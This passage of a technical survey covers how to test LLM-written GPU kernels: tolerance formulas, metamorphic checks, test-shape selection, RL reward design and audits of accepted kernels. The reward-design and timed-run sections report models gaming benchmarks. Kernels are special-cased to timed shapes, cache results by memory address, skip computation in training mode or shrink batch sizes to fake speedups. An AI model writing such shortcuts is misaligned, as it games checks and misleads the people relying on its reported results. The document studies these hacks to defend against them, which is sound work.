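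The formula also gives a sensible tolerance for the textbook matrix-vector kernel. With N = 2²⁰ and a scale of 262,000, it allows an error of about 128, so the difference of 53.5 passes. The method doesn't require earlier runs of a correct kernel, so it is practical for a new operator.

The formula has three weaknesses. First, rounding errors don't always cancel. Shi gives the example of multiplying 4,096 ones by a constant that bf16 rounds by 1/512, then summing the products. Every product has the same error, so the sum is off by exactly 8, while a bound that assumes independent errors allows only 1.42. Second, if scale is the size of the final sum, the tolerance becomes far too small when large terms cancel, so scale should reflect the sizes of the terms. Third, the formula covers only the summation. Rounding the result to bf16 can add an error of 0.4%, which the tolerance must also allow,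 so smaller mistakes go unnoticed.

Shi's tool, numoracle, handles these cases by calculating a separate tolerance for each output element. The tester writes the reference as a short program that specifies where the kernel rounds and to which format. The tool runs this program in fp64, computes an error bound for each value, and tracks errors that several values share. On one GPU, it caught 116 of 124 seeded bugs, while four ordinary tolerance rules caught between 59 and 83. It rejected none of 33,960 runs of correct kernels.

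Shi also tried 400 ways of tuning ordinary tolerances on Liger's kernels. Among those that rejected at most 1% of correct runs in every group of inputs, the best caught 31 of 53 seeded bugs, while numoracle caught 50. This is strong evidence that, at least for these kernels, no fixed tolerance works for both ordinary and unusual inputs.

The extra accuracy requires writing references, which took 10 to 29 lines each for Liger's kernels. If a reference is wrong about where the kernel rounds, it can cause false alarms. For a typical Liger kernel, building the reference and checking the output took about 21 milliseconds, while the kernel ran in about 0.1 milliseconds. The tool returned "inconclusive" for some extreme fp16 inputs because it could not rule out overflow.

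### Measures that do not depend on scale

A simpler remedy for tiny outputs is to divide the error by the size of the correct answer. Agarwal and colleagues require both of these, where y is the reference output and ŷ is the kernel's:

‖ŷ − y‖ / ‖y‖ < 0.02

max|ŷ − y| / max|y| < 0.05

The double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared elements. Multiplying all the outputs by a constant changes neither ratio, so a task with outputs near 10⁻⁶ gets the same treatment as one with outputs near 1. An all-zero answer scores exactly 1 on both ratios and fails.

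Like the averaged measures for quantized kernels, the first measure can miss an error in a small part of the output. If a softmax kernel leaves one of 4,096 equally large rows at zero, the first ratio is about 1/64, or 0.016, and the kernel passes. The second ratio is close to 1, so the kernel fails that test. Both measures can miss errors in small values when other values are much larger. If one row is 1,000 times as large as the rest, a kernel could return zeros for another row and still pass both tests. Calculating the ratios separately for each row avoids this.

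These thresholds suit bf16 and are loose for fp32. A kernel that makes every output 1% too large passes both.

Agarwal and colleagues add two checks that take little compute. One compares the share of nonzero values in the output with the share in the reference, which exposes a kernel that barely writes to its output. The other tests properties the output must have, such as softmax rows adding up to 1. Measuring relative error element by element is riskier because it divides by values near zero. The team once did this with a minimum divisor of 10⁻¹², and three correct convolutions appeared to be wrong by a factor of 10¹¹.

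### Exact comparison

Some operations need no tolerance. ReLU, clamping and taking a maximum return either an input value or a fixed constant, so a correct kernel matches the reference exactly. The same applies to operations that only move data, such as transposing a matrix or looking up rows in a table. Martínez and Sorensen produced formally verified kernels for KernelBench's 100 Level 1 tasks, proving exact equality for 14 and only approximate correctness for the other 86.

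Carefully chosen inputs can also make some of the other operations exact. Suppose a test fills two matrices with random whole numbers from −8 to 8. Every product is a whole number no larger than 64 in magnitude, and with K = 4,096 no partial sum exceeds 262,144 in magnitude. An fp32 total can hold all of these values exactly, so the order of addition doesn't matter. TF32 and bf16 also hold the inputs exactly. Any difference between an fp32 output and the reference is therefore caused by a bug, such as a missing term or a wrong index.

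This whole-number test can't detect low precision in the multiplication, because TF32 gives the same answer as full fp32. A suite can check the algorithm with whole numbers and the rounding with ordinary random numbers, compared within a tolerance.

### When the reference is wrong

All these methods assume that the reference computes the right function. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler*, studied 116 confirmed bugs that made torch.compile, PyTorch's tool for making models faster, produce wrong outputs without an error message. Bugs of this kind made up 19.2% of the high-priority problems reported to PyTorch in the year to April 2025.

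In one example, a model returns the next number in the list 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 on each call. The compiled version returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5 because it reused an outdated version of the program. The largest group, 25 of the 116, involved operations that overwrite a tensor in place, usually when another tensor shared the same memory. Others occurred only with empty tensors, infinities, very large values or unusual settings. A broad test suite includes these cases, so it is more likely than KernelBench's check to run into a bug in the reference.

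The sampled bugs come from closed reports and have causes that developers confirmed, but recent versions still have bugs. The same team's testing tool found 23 new ones, all of which PyTorch's developers confirmed. A test should therefore take its correct answers from ordinary PyTorch and use torch.compile only as a speed baseline. Ordinary PyTorch has bugs too, such as the errors on Apple GPUs described earlier, but it avoids the ones the compiler adds.

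If the kernel and PyTorch disagree, the tester can run a plain fp64 loop on the CPU as a second reference and see which one it matches. The loop should share as little code as possible with PyTorch, since two programs that call the same library can make the same mistake.

Running the second reference only after a failure can keep a correct kernel from being rejected because the first reference is wrong, but it doesn't catch a wrong kernel that matches a wrong reference. It is better to compare the two references on every test input before testing any kernels. The comparison is needed only once, and the tester can then investigate or remove the inputs on which the references disagree.

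### Checks that need no reference

A metamorphic relation is a rule about how the output should change when the input changes in a known way. A test based on such a rule runs the kernel on both inputs and compares the outputs with each other. The test is useful when the reference is in doubt, or is too slow or too large to run.

Adding the same constant to every element of a row should leave the softmax output unchanged, just as subtracting the row's largest element does.

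Checking this relation catches the softmax tail bug, in which padding adds an extra term to the total. In the earlier example, the buggy kernel returned 0.237 as the first output for the row (−1, −2, −3). Adding 10 to each entry gives (9, 8, 7), for which the kernel returns 0.665. The two outputs should be equal, so at least one is wrong, and the test reveals the bug without needing a correct answer for comparison.

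The addition must not introduce rounding. In bf16, numbers near 100 are 0.5 apart, so adding 100 to 0.3 gives 100.5 and changes the problem. One solution is to use multiples of 1/8 between −8 and 8 as inputs and add 8, because every sum is then exact in bf16.

Other operations have their own relations to check. Doubling one input matrix should exactly double a matrix product, provided nothing overflows or becomes subnormal. Reordering the elements of a softmax row should reorder the outputs in the same way.

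A wrong kernel can satisfy a relation, so these tests work best alongside other checks. The table shows the results of four checks on faulty fp32 kernels for KernelBench's softmax task, assuming that positions the kernel doesn't write contain zeros.

| Fault | allclose at 0.01 | Relative error below 0.02 | Rows add up to 1 | Same output after adding 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | Pass | Fail (1.00) | Fail (0) | Pass |
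| Half the positions skipped | Pass | Fail (0.71) | Fail (0.5) | Pass |
| Values one position too far right | Pass | Fail (0.39) | Pass | Pass |
| Softmax over chunks of 1,024 | Pass | Fail (383) | Fail (384) | Pass |
| Largest element not subtracted | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail (NaN) |

The relation catches only the last fault, but no other check in the table catches it. The two checks that need no reference can't confirm that a kernel computes softmax, even when used together. A kernel that doubles its inputs before applying softmax passes both, because its rows still add up to 1 and don't change when the test adds a constant to every input. A small example with a known answer exposes this error. For the row (0, ln 3), softmax gives (0.25, 0.75), while the faulty kernel returns (0.1, 0.9).

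## Using the test suite in a speedup reward

A reward has to quickly turn the results of all these tests into one score per kernel. *Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model to write kernels. In this method, a program scores each kernel, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. Each training step produced 512 kernels (8 tasks, 16 attempts per task and 4 versions per attempt), so 40 steps meant scoring about 20,000. At that volume, a suite needs carefully chosen cases and has to reject bad kernels early.

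### Cheap tests first

*AutoKernel* describes a workable procedure in which an agent edits a single file and a test program that the agent cannot change checks the kernel in five stages. The program rejects the kernel at the first failure and measures speed only after all five stages pass.

| Stage | What it runs | What it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke test | One small input, such as 128 by 128 | Compilation errors, wrong output shapes, large numerical errors |
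| Shape sweep | 8 to 10 input configurations in fp16, bf16 and fp32 | Faults that depend on size or format |
| Numerical stability | Extreme values and near-zero variance | Overflow and unstable formulas |
| Determinism | The same input three times, with bit-identical outputs required | Threads that interfere with each other |
| Edge cases | Sizes 1,023, 1,537 and 4,097 | Masking and tail errors |

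The absolute tolerance is 0.01 for fp16, 0.02 for bf16 and 0.0001 for fp32. The determinism stage is appropriate when the contract requires identical results on every run. If the contract allows small differences between runs, the suite should compare the results within a tolerance instead.

The smoke test takes less than a second, and all five stages take about 30 seconds. A kernel must pass every stage, so testing can stop at the first failure, and the order of the stages affects the average testing time but not which kernels pass. If one stage takes 1 second, another takes 15, and each rejects 30% of kernels, running the short stage first takes an average of 1 + 0.7 × 15 = 11.5 seconds per kernel, while the reverse order takes 15 + 0.7 × 1 = 15.7. If the stages reject kernels independently, the fastest approach is to run them in increasing order of running time divided by the share of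 kernels they reject.

For matrix multiplication, the shape sweep uses cubes with sides of 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096, plus four other shapes:

| M | N | K | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 1,024 | 1,024 | A tall matrix |
| 1,024 | 1,024 | 8,192 | Long sums |
| 4,096 | 4,096 | 512 | A pattern from attention layers |
| 4,096 | 11,008 | 4,096 | A pattern from feed-forward layers |

Every dimension in the sweep is a multiple of 128, the tile size of AutoKernel's starter kernel, so that kernel never processes a partial tile. The textbook kernel that drops the remainder of M·N/1024 would also pass on all eight shapes.

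The edge-case stage can expose that kernel, but only through a single unwritten output. A 1,023 by 1,023 result has 1,046,529 elements, one more than a multiple of 1,024, so the kernel leaves one unwritten. The same happens for square results of size 1,537 and 4,097. A 33 by 65 result takes much less compute to test and leaves 97 of its 2,145 outputs unwritten. Tests of small boundary shapes like this one, including dimensions of 0 and 1, could run straight after the smoke test.

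Whether 30 seconds of testing per kernel is a long time depends on the rest of the system. Testing Kevin's 512 kernels per step would take 4.3 GPU-hours, or 32 minutes on the eight GPUs that Baronio and colleagues used, though early rejections would reduce this. *CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) timed each candidate for 30 minutes to get a stable speed measurement, so 30 seconds of tests would add less than 2%.

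### Choosing 32 cases out of 288

Suppose a suite has 8 shapes, 3 dtypes, 3 layouts and 4 families of input values. Testing every combination takes 8 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 288 cases. Pairwise testing requires only that every pair of settings, such as fp16 with a transposed layout, appear in at least one case. This takes at least 32 cases, because there are 8 × 4 = 32 pairs of a shape and a value family, and each case covers only one of them.

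Thirty-two cases are also enough. Number the shapes s = 0 to 7, the value families v = 0 to 3, and the dtypes and layouts 0 to 2. Then run each shape with each family, using

dtype = (s + v) mod 3

layout = (s + 2v) mod 3

where "mod 3" means the remainder after dividing by 3. For example, shape 5 with family 2 gets dtype 1 (the remainder of 7) and layout 0 (the remainder of 9). These 32 cases include every pair.

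Pairwise testing can miss a fault that needs three settings at once. For example, an fp16 running total gets stuck only if the dtype is fp16, the row is long and its values keep pushing the total in one direction. The 32 cases cover 100 of the 300 possible triples, so any particular triple has a one in three chance of being tested. If a fault needs a specific setting of all four factors, the chance is one in nine.

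A tester should therefore add the triples that known bugs require. Shuffling the numbering before each evaluation also helps, because each shuffle covers a different third of the triples. Ten evaluations have a 98% chance of including a given triple at least once. A kernel scored only once doesn't benefit from this, but a model that keeps writing the same fault will lose the reward about a third of the time.

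A pair can also appear in a case that cannot reveal the fault. In the set above, three of the nine pairs of a dtype and a layout occur only with value family 1. If that family put a NaN in every row, a softmax test would check almost nothing about those three pairs, so NaN and infinity should have separate tests.

### Visible and private shapes

The model needs to be given the shapes that the reward will time. Zhang and colleagues describe a GPT-5.5 kernel that combines several operations over 64 channels. With the channel count fixed in the code, the kernel runs 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch. The benefit varies by operator. When Agarwal and colleagues added exact shapes to their prompts, the change fixed a real defect in elementwise kernels but left the tile sizes unchanged in 12 of 19 matrix multiplications.

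The same information lets a model write shortcuts for the test. Zhang and colleagues found four such shortcuts among fast kernels that had passed their hidden tests. When they removed the input code and configuration from the prompts and regenerated the kernels, none of the four shortcuts still worked. However, a prompt without shapes also prevents legitimate tuning. The earlier softmax prompt is a better compromise because it includes the timed shape but keeps the other test shapes private.

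A fixed list of private test shapes does not stay private for long if the model gets feedback. During training, Kevin received a report on its earlier versions of a kernel before writing each new one. If such a report showed that the output was wrong at length 257, the model could add a special case for 257 and leave the underlying bug in place. Zhang and colleagues warn of this risk for hidden input values, and it applies equally to shapes. A suite can give detailed feedback on a few public practice shapes, report only pass or fail on the private ones, and draw new private shapes for each evaluation.

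The suite should still use the same draws for all kernels that are compared with each other. Kevin's training compares the kernels written for one task and reinforces those that score above average. If each kernel were tested on different shapes, some would score higher only because their shapes were easier. The suite can use one stored seed for the whole group and a new seed at the next step.

Random draws also let some faulty kernels through. A kernel that fails at 5% of shapes has a 66% chance of passing eight draws (0.95⁸), but only a 0.6% chance of passing 100. A search that tries hundreds of kernels and keeps the fastest will tend to keep a faulty one that passed by chance, so the kernel it selects needs a longer test on new shapes before use.

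### Checking the timed runs

Every shape used for timing also needs a correctness test. The ReLU kernel that returned its input unchanged did so only at the timed shape, 4,096 by 393,216. It could pass tests on a thousand private shapes that didn't include that one, and still be rewarded for a speedup of 374 times.

Zhang and colleagues catch it by testing the timed shape with the original inputs, those inputs multiplied by 3 and by 0.01, and those inputs with their signs reversed. The reversed inputs caused the most failures overall. Testing private shapes as well as these private values covers both kinds of shortcut.

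A kernel can also detect the timed runs by something other than shape:

- Li and colleagues found that their model had learned to store results by the input's memory address. When a later input had the same address, the kernel returned the old result.
- Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. Kernel*, show generated code that skipped the real computation when PyTorch was in training mode, which was the default during timing. Their system now runs the code in both training and evaluation modes and rejects it if no generated kernel runs in either.

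The safest approach is to check the timed runs themselves. The test program can write new values into the same input memory between runs, save a few randomly chosen outputs, and compare them with the reference after the clock stops. Baronio and colleagues also run the new kernel before the reference, so that its output memory cannot already hold the reference's answer.

A final check compares the measured time with what the hardware can do. Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab recommends calculating the minimum time for the arithmetic and for the memory traffic, then taking the larger. ReLU on that fp32 tensor must read 6.4 GB and write another 6.4 GB. An H100 moves at most 3.35 TB per second, so this takes at least 3.8 milliseconds. PyTorch takes 6.97 milliseconds, so a correct kernel can be at most about 1.8 times as fast. Agarwal and colleagues investigated their wrong softmax kernel only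 because its 283x speedup was physically impossible. This check can't catch a kernel that skips a tenth of the work, because its speed would still be plausible.

### Scoring several shapes

If a kernel is correct at only one of eight shapes, where it runs ten times as fast as the reference, its reward depends heavily on how the other seven are scored.

| Scoring rule | Credit for correctness | Credit × speedup |
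|---|---|---|
| Test only the shape where the kernel works | 1 | 10 |
| Give credit for the fraction of shapes passed | 1/8 | 1.25 |
| Require every shape to pass | 0 | 0 |

With fractional credit, a kernel that is wrong at seven of eight shapes would outscore a fully correct kernel that only matches PyTorch's speed, because the correct kernel scores 1. If the contract covers all eight shapes, a kernel should have to pass all of them to earn any credit for speed.

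Under this rule, a kernel with one small bug scores the same as code that doesn't compile, so the model may get little signal early in training. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* uses a different reward for each case. Code that doesn't compile scores 0, a kernel that compiles but fails a test scores 0.1 however fast it is, and a correct kernel scores between 0.5 and 4.0 depending on its speed.

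Even small rewards for partial success can backfire. When Baronio and colleagues gave credit for code that compiled or ran, their model began to produce kernels that compiled but weren't correct. There is little evidence yet on whether the ladder avoids this problem. In the verifier's trial, a model proposed 320 edits to existing kernels, but 208 could not be applied because the model had misquoted the lines it wanted to change. The tests caught 37 edits that broke a kernel, and none of the 52 that passed made a kernel faster. If the model gets several attempts, a suite can report partial success as written feedback and leave it out of the reward.

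For correct kernels, the score also has to combine the speedups at different shapes. The geometric mean multiplies the n speedups and takes the nth root. For a kernel that is 3 times as fast at one shape and level with PyTorch at the other seven, it is

(3 × 1⁷)^(1/8) = 3^(1/8) ≈ 1.15

The ordinary average is 1.25, and a reward that timed only the fast shape would give 3. In a geometric mean, a speedup and an equal slowdown cancel out. If a kernel is 3 times as fast at one shape and 3 times as slow at another, the geometric mean of its speedups is 1, while the ordinary average is 1.67.

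Equal weights make sense if nobody knows how often each shape will occur. With records from a real workload, the score can instead estimate the total time saved. If a fraction f of the running time goes to shapes where the kernel is s times as fast, and the rest is unchanged, the overall speedup is

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

With f = 0.7 and s = 3, this gives 1.88. AutoKernel uses the same formula to decide which of a model's kernels to optimize first.

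### Input coverage in training systems

Training systems have mostly varied the input values and kept one shape per task. Baronio and colleagues tested Kevin's kernels on random values at each task's predefined size, and acknowledge that the speedups they report are accurate only for those sizes on the GPUs they used.

CUDA-L1 required a match on 1,000 random inputs, because Li and colleagues found five insufficient. This seems to conflict with the KernelBench experiment, in which 100 random inputs gave the same results as five. The reason may be that the KernelBench kernels came from models that hadn't been trained against the check, while CUDA-L1's training rewarded any kernel that passed it. CUDA-L1's tasks come from KernelBench, so the extra inputs probably differed only in their values. CUDA-L1's model also learned to make kernels look faster by reducing the batch size and other dimensions,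 which the prompt now forbids.

The systems from 2026 did not test kernels on broader inputs. Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CUDA Agent*, built 6,000 training tasks and removed those whose outputs were constant or barely changed with the input. But they followed KernelBench in testing each kernel on five random inputs. Liu and colleagues describe a fixed protocol with several random inputs.

These systems differ more in how much reward a wrong kernel could get. The table compares the rewards for a correct kernel that is 1.2 times as fast as PyTorch and for the ReLU shortcut, assuming the shortcut passed each system's checks.

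| System | Reward formula | Honest kernel | ReLU shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kevin, by Baronio and colleagues | 0.3 + speedup | 1.5 | 374.3 |
| CUDA-L1, by Li and colleagues | Speedup | 1.2 | 374 |
| Dr. Kernel, by Liu and colleagues | 1 + speedup, counting at most 3 | 2.2 | 4 |
| CUDA Agent, by Dai and colleagues | 1, 2 or 3, depending on which PyTorch baselines the kernel beats by over 5% | 2 or 3 | 3 |

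CUDA-L1's figures are from before it limits how far one score can stand out from the rest. It also has a second model review kernels whose reward jumps suddenly. Safeguards like these keep a single false accept from dominating training, but the shortcut still scores at least as well as the honest kernel in every row.

The published results cannot show whether the trained models write kernels that work at shapes other than the one tested. Kevin's training raised the share of tasks with a correct kernel from 56% to 82%, and CUDA Agent reached 98.8% on KernelBench. Both figures come from checks at one shape per task, so a model that had learned to write kernels only for that shape could score just as well.

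No published experiment seems to have trained one model with a single shape per task and another with many, then compared them on new shapes. Yu, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automated Kernel Generation in the Era of LLMs*, review eleven systems that train models on feedback about their kernels, and mention no such comparison. The experiment would train two copies of the same model on the same tasks, with the same prompts and number of kernels. One copy's reward would depend on correctness at the timed shape only, and the other's would also depend on correctness at newly drawn shapes. Testing both copies on unfamiliar tasks and shapes would show whether broader tests teach a model to write more general kernels, and timing their kernels at the original shapes would show how much speed is lost.

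## What broader tests find in kernels already accepted

Seeded bugs show which faults a test can catch, but not how often generated kernels contain them. Estimating that frequency requires running broader tests on kernels that have already passed an ordinary check. Shah and Shrestha did this in August 2026 for *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*. Of 2,638 accepted kernels, 62.1% failed at least one of their tests, and 39.5% failed a test that needs no tolerance. Interpreting these figures requires knowing where the kernels came from and which tests they failed.

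### From 8,920 kernels to 2,638

GPT-5, released in August 2025, wrote these kernels in Triton to replace PyTorch modules. It had five turns per task and received a report on correctness and speed after each one. Liu and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Dr. Kernel, to imitate this work, so Dr. Kernel could also have learned the kernels' faults.

Shah and Shrestha narrowed the released set in four steps:

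| Requirement | Kernels left |
|---|---|
| None | 8,920 |
| The task involves matrix multiplication, attention, softmax, a scan (running total), normalization, convolution or a reduction | 3,134 |
| The release records a speedup above zero | 2,970 |
| The task has a floating-point input that the tests can change | 2,919 |
| The kernel has no compilation error or similar failure that the audit's own software might have caused | 2,638 |

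The list of operations leaves out purely elementwise functions such as ReLU. Zhang and colleagues consider activations among the operations where shortcuts are simplest, so the audit may undercount shortcuts.

The release does not record whether each kernel was correct, so Shah and Shrestha treated a recorded speedup as proof of acceptance. This is reasonable because Liu and colleagues measure speed only for kernels that pass their correctness check. It is not completely reliable, since Shah and Shrestha found a recorded speedup for one kernel whose output their program could not read. However, KernelBench's original check also passed 93.7% of the 2,638 kernels, so most would count as correct by the usual standard.

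### Ten gates and their results

The audit compares each kernel with its task's own PyTorch module, which computes in fp32. Shah and Shrestha call their twelve tests gates, and the table shows ten of them. The gradient gate could not run here because the kernels do not compute gradients, and the hardware-limit gate could not run because the release lacks the necessary compilation data. Each rate covers only the kernels that the gate could test.

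| Gate | What the kernel must do | Failures | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXC-01 | Return NaN and infinity exactly where the reference does | 868 | 34.2% |
| CMP-01 | Match on random values, zeros, very large and very small values, and long inputs | 608 | 23.6% |
| CMP-03 | Match at new shapes | 420 | 18.1% |
| PRC-02 | Keep an fp32 running total for fp16 inputs | 352 | 13.8% |
| ORD-01 | Keep the error of a sum within a bound based on √N | 351 | 13.7% |
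| PRC-01 | Match in fp32, fp16 and bf16 | 287 | 11.3% |
| EXC-02 | Treat subnormals as the reference does | 238 | 9.3% |
| ORD-03 | Match on an input that exposes a bad order of addition | 136 | 5.3% |
| ORD-02 | Return identical bytes on five runs | 126 | 4.9% |
| RES-01 | Leave the output on the same device as the input | 45 | 1.8% |

In all, 1,639 kernels failed at least one gate, which is the 62.1%. The 39.5% is a separate count of 1,043 kernels with a fault that no choice of tolerance could excuse:

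- 868 lost a NaN or an infinity
- 126 gave different outputs on repeated runs
- 62 failed to run
- 25 reused the same output memory
- 16 caused a GPU error

These add up to more than 1,043 because 54 of the kernels that lost a NaN or an infinity also had another fault on the list. Shah and Shrestha left subnormals out of this count. Including them would raise the share to 43.7%.

The NaN gate accounts for most of the 1,043 kernels. Without it, the count falls to 229, or 8.7%. The share of kernels that fail any gate falls less, from 62.1% to 42.9%.

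Many of the 229 failures are debatable too. The 126 kernels that varied between runs failed because the gate allows no difference. If a kernel's threads add to a shared total in whatever order they finish, the last digits of its results can change while every result stays accurate. Shah and Shrestha also say that some of the 62 failures to run look like software problems. The other 41 kernels, or 1.6%, reused output memory or caused a GPU error, which is hard to defend under any contract.

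The share of kernels that are wrong may be higher than 1.6%, because most wrong answers are ordinary numbers that are too far from the right ones, and finding those requires a tolerance. CMP-01, the gate for varied values, found 608 kernels with such answers.

Which figure to use depends on what inputs the kernels are required to handle. The 39.5% is more relevant to an engineer who wants to use these kernels in a training run, because losing a NaN can hide a failed calculation. The NaN gate matters less for judging how well GPT-5 did the task it received, since a kernel's author may never have meant to support NaN inputs.

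In the tolerance-free count, 59.1% of kernels for reductions, such as sums and maxima, had a fault, compared with 25% to 35% for each other type of operation. Triton's maximum function ignores NaN by default, which may explain part of the gap.

### What the shape gate measured

The gate tested about 2,320 kernels at new shapes, and 420 of them (18.1%) failed. It skipped about 318 others, mainly because their references could not run at the new shapes. For example, a PyTorch module with a weight matrix for 4,096 inputs cannot accept 4,097, so a test can vary only the number of rows.

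According to the paper, the gate varies batch, length and width, but neither the main text nor the appendix lists the sizes, so readers cannot tell whether they include 1, a prime, or one more than a power of two. The choice of sizes greatly changed the results for Sarkar's seeded softmax bugs, so a different list could have produced a noticeably different rate here.

The 420 failures also include different behaviors. At least 40 kernels rejected a new shape, which is the safe response for a kernel that supports only one shape. Others returned wrong numbers. Some of these may also have been wrong at the original shape, because the shape and value gates use the same threshold, and a kernel too imprecise to pass one will often fail the other.

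The 18.1% is therefore not the share of kernels that are correct at one shape but silently wrong at others. Shah and Shrestha released every kernel's result on every gate, so someone could estimate that share by counting the kernels that pass the value gate but fail at new shapes.

### The comparison with KernelBench's check

Shah and Shrestha also ran KernelBench's original check on the same kernels.

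| | Passes every gate | Fails a gate |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench accepts | 985 | 1,487 |
| KernelBench rejects | 14 | 152 |

KernelBench's original check caught only 152 of the 1,639 kernels that fail at least one gate, or 9%. With the stricter tolerances of later versions, it caught 376, or 23%. The original check still missed most failures when the NaN gate was excluded, catching at most 152 of the remaining 1,132 failing kernels, or 13%.

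Tightening a tolerance can turn a pass into a failure but never the reverse, so a stricter version of KernelBench's check would disagree with the original in only one direction. Shah and Shrestha claim it would disagree in both, so their argument that the lopsided split of 1,487 to 14 must reveal a blind spot does not work. Better evidence of a blind spot is that 958 of the 1,487 have a fault from the tolerance-free list, which no tighter tolerance would have caught on KernelBench's inputs. Most of those faults involve NaN or infinity, which KernelBench's inputs never contain.

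*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) estimated the size of the same problem with older models and a different method. Using extra test cases written by a language model, it found that KernelBench overestimated the rate of correct kernels by 31%. For example, KernelBench had wrongly accepted a normalization kernel. If that kernel launches more threads than the row has elements, the extra threads read uninitialized memory. A test with a short row could expose this.

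### Is the verifier too strict?

Shah and Shrestha offer four defenses against the charge that their gates would fail almost anything.

The first is the run described earlier, in which seven of Shah and Shrestha's own kernels passed but the shape gate applied to only one. The gate had earlier exposed a missing check in one of the other six, which took its number of channels from the input without checking that the weights had the same number. Shah and Shrestha added the check to both the kernel and its reference. The reference now rejects the mismatched input, so the gate no longer applies to that kernel. They also wrote nineteen broken kernels, and the verifier rejected every one.

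Shah and Shrestha also measured how far each threshold is from the errors of correct and wrong kernels. The shape gate's threshold is 147 times a correct kernel's error, and the smallest error from a wrong kernel is 57 times the threshold. These margins are wide, but they come from known operations in full precision. A kernel that multiplies matrices in the less precise TF32 mode could exceed the threshold without containing a bug. When they excluded all matrix multiplications, the share of kernels that failed a gate barely changed, at 61.9%.

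The third defense is that their copy of KernelBench's check agreed with KernelBench's own code on 98.5% of 1,030 kernels. This confirms that the comparison was fair to KernelBench, but it is not evidence that the kernels the gates rejected are wrong.

Finally, they examined 31 disputed kernels by hand, choosing some from each type of failure:

| Verdict | Kernels |
|---|---|
| Broken outright | 16 |
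| A real error, but one that depends on the tolerance | 8 |
| Outside the scope of the audit | 7 |

One of the 16 is a normalization kernel that returns NaN when its inputs are a million, although the correct answer is an ordinary number. The hand audit is the most direct of the four defenses, but it supports a weaker claim than the headline figures do, because only about half the disputed kernels were clearly broken. It cannot give an overall error rate, because Shah and Shrestha did not pick the kernels at random. They also based each verdict on the gate's definition and the recorded failure, so the audit is not fully independent of the verifier.

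The results do not depend on one version of PyTorch. On an older version, 68.6% of a sample of 245 kernels failed at least one gate. The larger uncertainty is what the contract should require. When Shah and Shrestha removed four gates that involve precision, rounding or subnormals, 54.7% of the kernels still failed at least one of the remaining gates. Those included the NaN gate, and they do not report a rate with that gate removed as well.

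### A second corpus, written in CUDA

Shah and Shrestha repeated the audit on kernels from Sakana AI's archive. The company released the archive in February 2025, so the models that generated the kernels are older than GPT-5. The archive has a column that marks kernels as correct, so Shah and Shrestha did not have to infer acceptance from a speedup.

As mentioned earlier, every kernel failed on precision. Apart from that, 43 of the 213 (20.2%) failed something:

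| Fault | Kernels |
|---|---|
| Wrong or unable to run at a new shape | 37 |
| Different treatment of subnormals | 9 |
| Different outputs on repeated runs | 4 |
| Wrong on varied values | 1 |

Six of the 43 appear more than once. The NaN gate, which produced most of the tolerance-free failures in the Triton kernels, produced none of these. Shape failures are about as common as before, at 37 of 213 (17.4%).

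The similarity of the two shape figures may be a coincidence. Shah and Shrestha took the first suitable kernels in the archive's set of single operations, not a random sample, so the 213 may cover only a few kinds of operation. If many of them are matrix multiplications, that could also explain why no NaNs were lost, because a matrix multiplication usually passes a NaN through without special code. Still, the result suggests that failures at new shapes are not limited to Triton or GPT-5.

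### Flawed tasks are not specialized kernels

Removing flawed benchmark tasks can eliminate some large speedups, even without testing new shapes. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, also from Sakana AI, used several models from 2025, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to write fast kernels for 200 KernelBench tasks. The mean speedup fell from 3.13 to 1.49 after the team removed flawed tasks.

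The team removed close to 90 of the 200 tasks. Some had tiny or nearly constant outputs, the problem METR had described. But about 60 were removed only because Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged the PyTorch reference to be inefficient. A kernel can be correct on every input and still run faster than a slow reference, so the fall from 3.13 to 1.49 does not measure how many kernels were wrong.

One task in the paper averages the channels of an image into one and then applies softmax over that single channel. Softmax of a single finite number is always 1, so the correct output is the same constant everywhere. The generated kernel just writes this constant and runs 124 times as fast as PyTorch. Testing on a broader range of inputs cannot catch this because the output is correct, so the task itself needs to be fixed.

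The other task multiplies a diagonal matrix by an ordinary one. The reference builds the whole diagonal matrix, which is mostly zeros, and runs a full matrix multiplication. The generated kernel instead multiplies each row by a single number, which is 51 times as fast. This is a good optimization, and the paper presents the task as an example of a slow reference.

The published code also contains a shape bug. Each block covers 8 rows and 128 columns, and the kernel writes zeros at positions outside the matrix, where it should write nothing. If the matrix has 100 columns, the 28 extra positions at the end of each row are the first 28 positions of the next row in memory, so the kernel can replace correct values with zeros, depending on which thread writes last. After the final row, it writes past the end of the tensor. At 4096 by 4096, the blocks fit exactly and the output is correct. A single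 test with 100 columns could expose the bug, which stays hidden if the task is removed because its reference is slow.

The paper's own benchmark, robust-kbench, tests each kernel at more than one setting. For a linear layer, for example, the speed test uses 64 rows, 128 inputs and 10 outputs, and the correctness tests add a batch of 4 rows and a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs. A kernel must pass with every size, weight initialization method and random seed, at a tolerance of 0.00001. This is better than testing one shape, but in this example no dimension is 1, prime or adjacent to a power of two. The paper does not report how many kernels passed at one setting and failed at another, so there is no catch rate to compare with the 18.1%.

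The team also asked language models to predict from the code whether a kernel was correct. After tuning, the models were right about numerical errors 73% of the time, on a set of 30 kernels where guessing would score about 50%. These predictions can save time by filtering out weak candidates, but they are too inaccurate to replace running the kernel.

### Kernels run at settings the search never measured

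Newer models wrote fewer kernels that gave wrong answers at a new setting, but many of their kernels lost their speed there. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 on 22 tasks for Apple GPUs. In each round, a model revised the best kernel so far. The search program kept the revision if it scored higher on a few known settings, and gave no credit to a kernel that was wrong at any of them. After the last round, Gallego ran the final kernel at a setting not used in the search, such as a new size, a different prime number or a different distribution of values.

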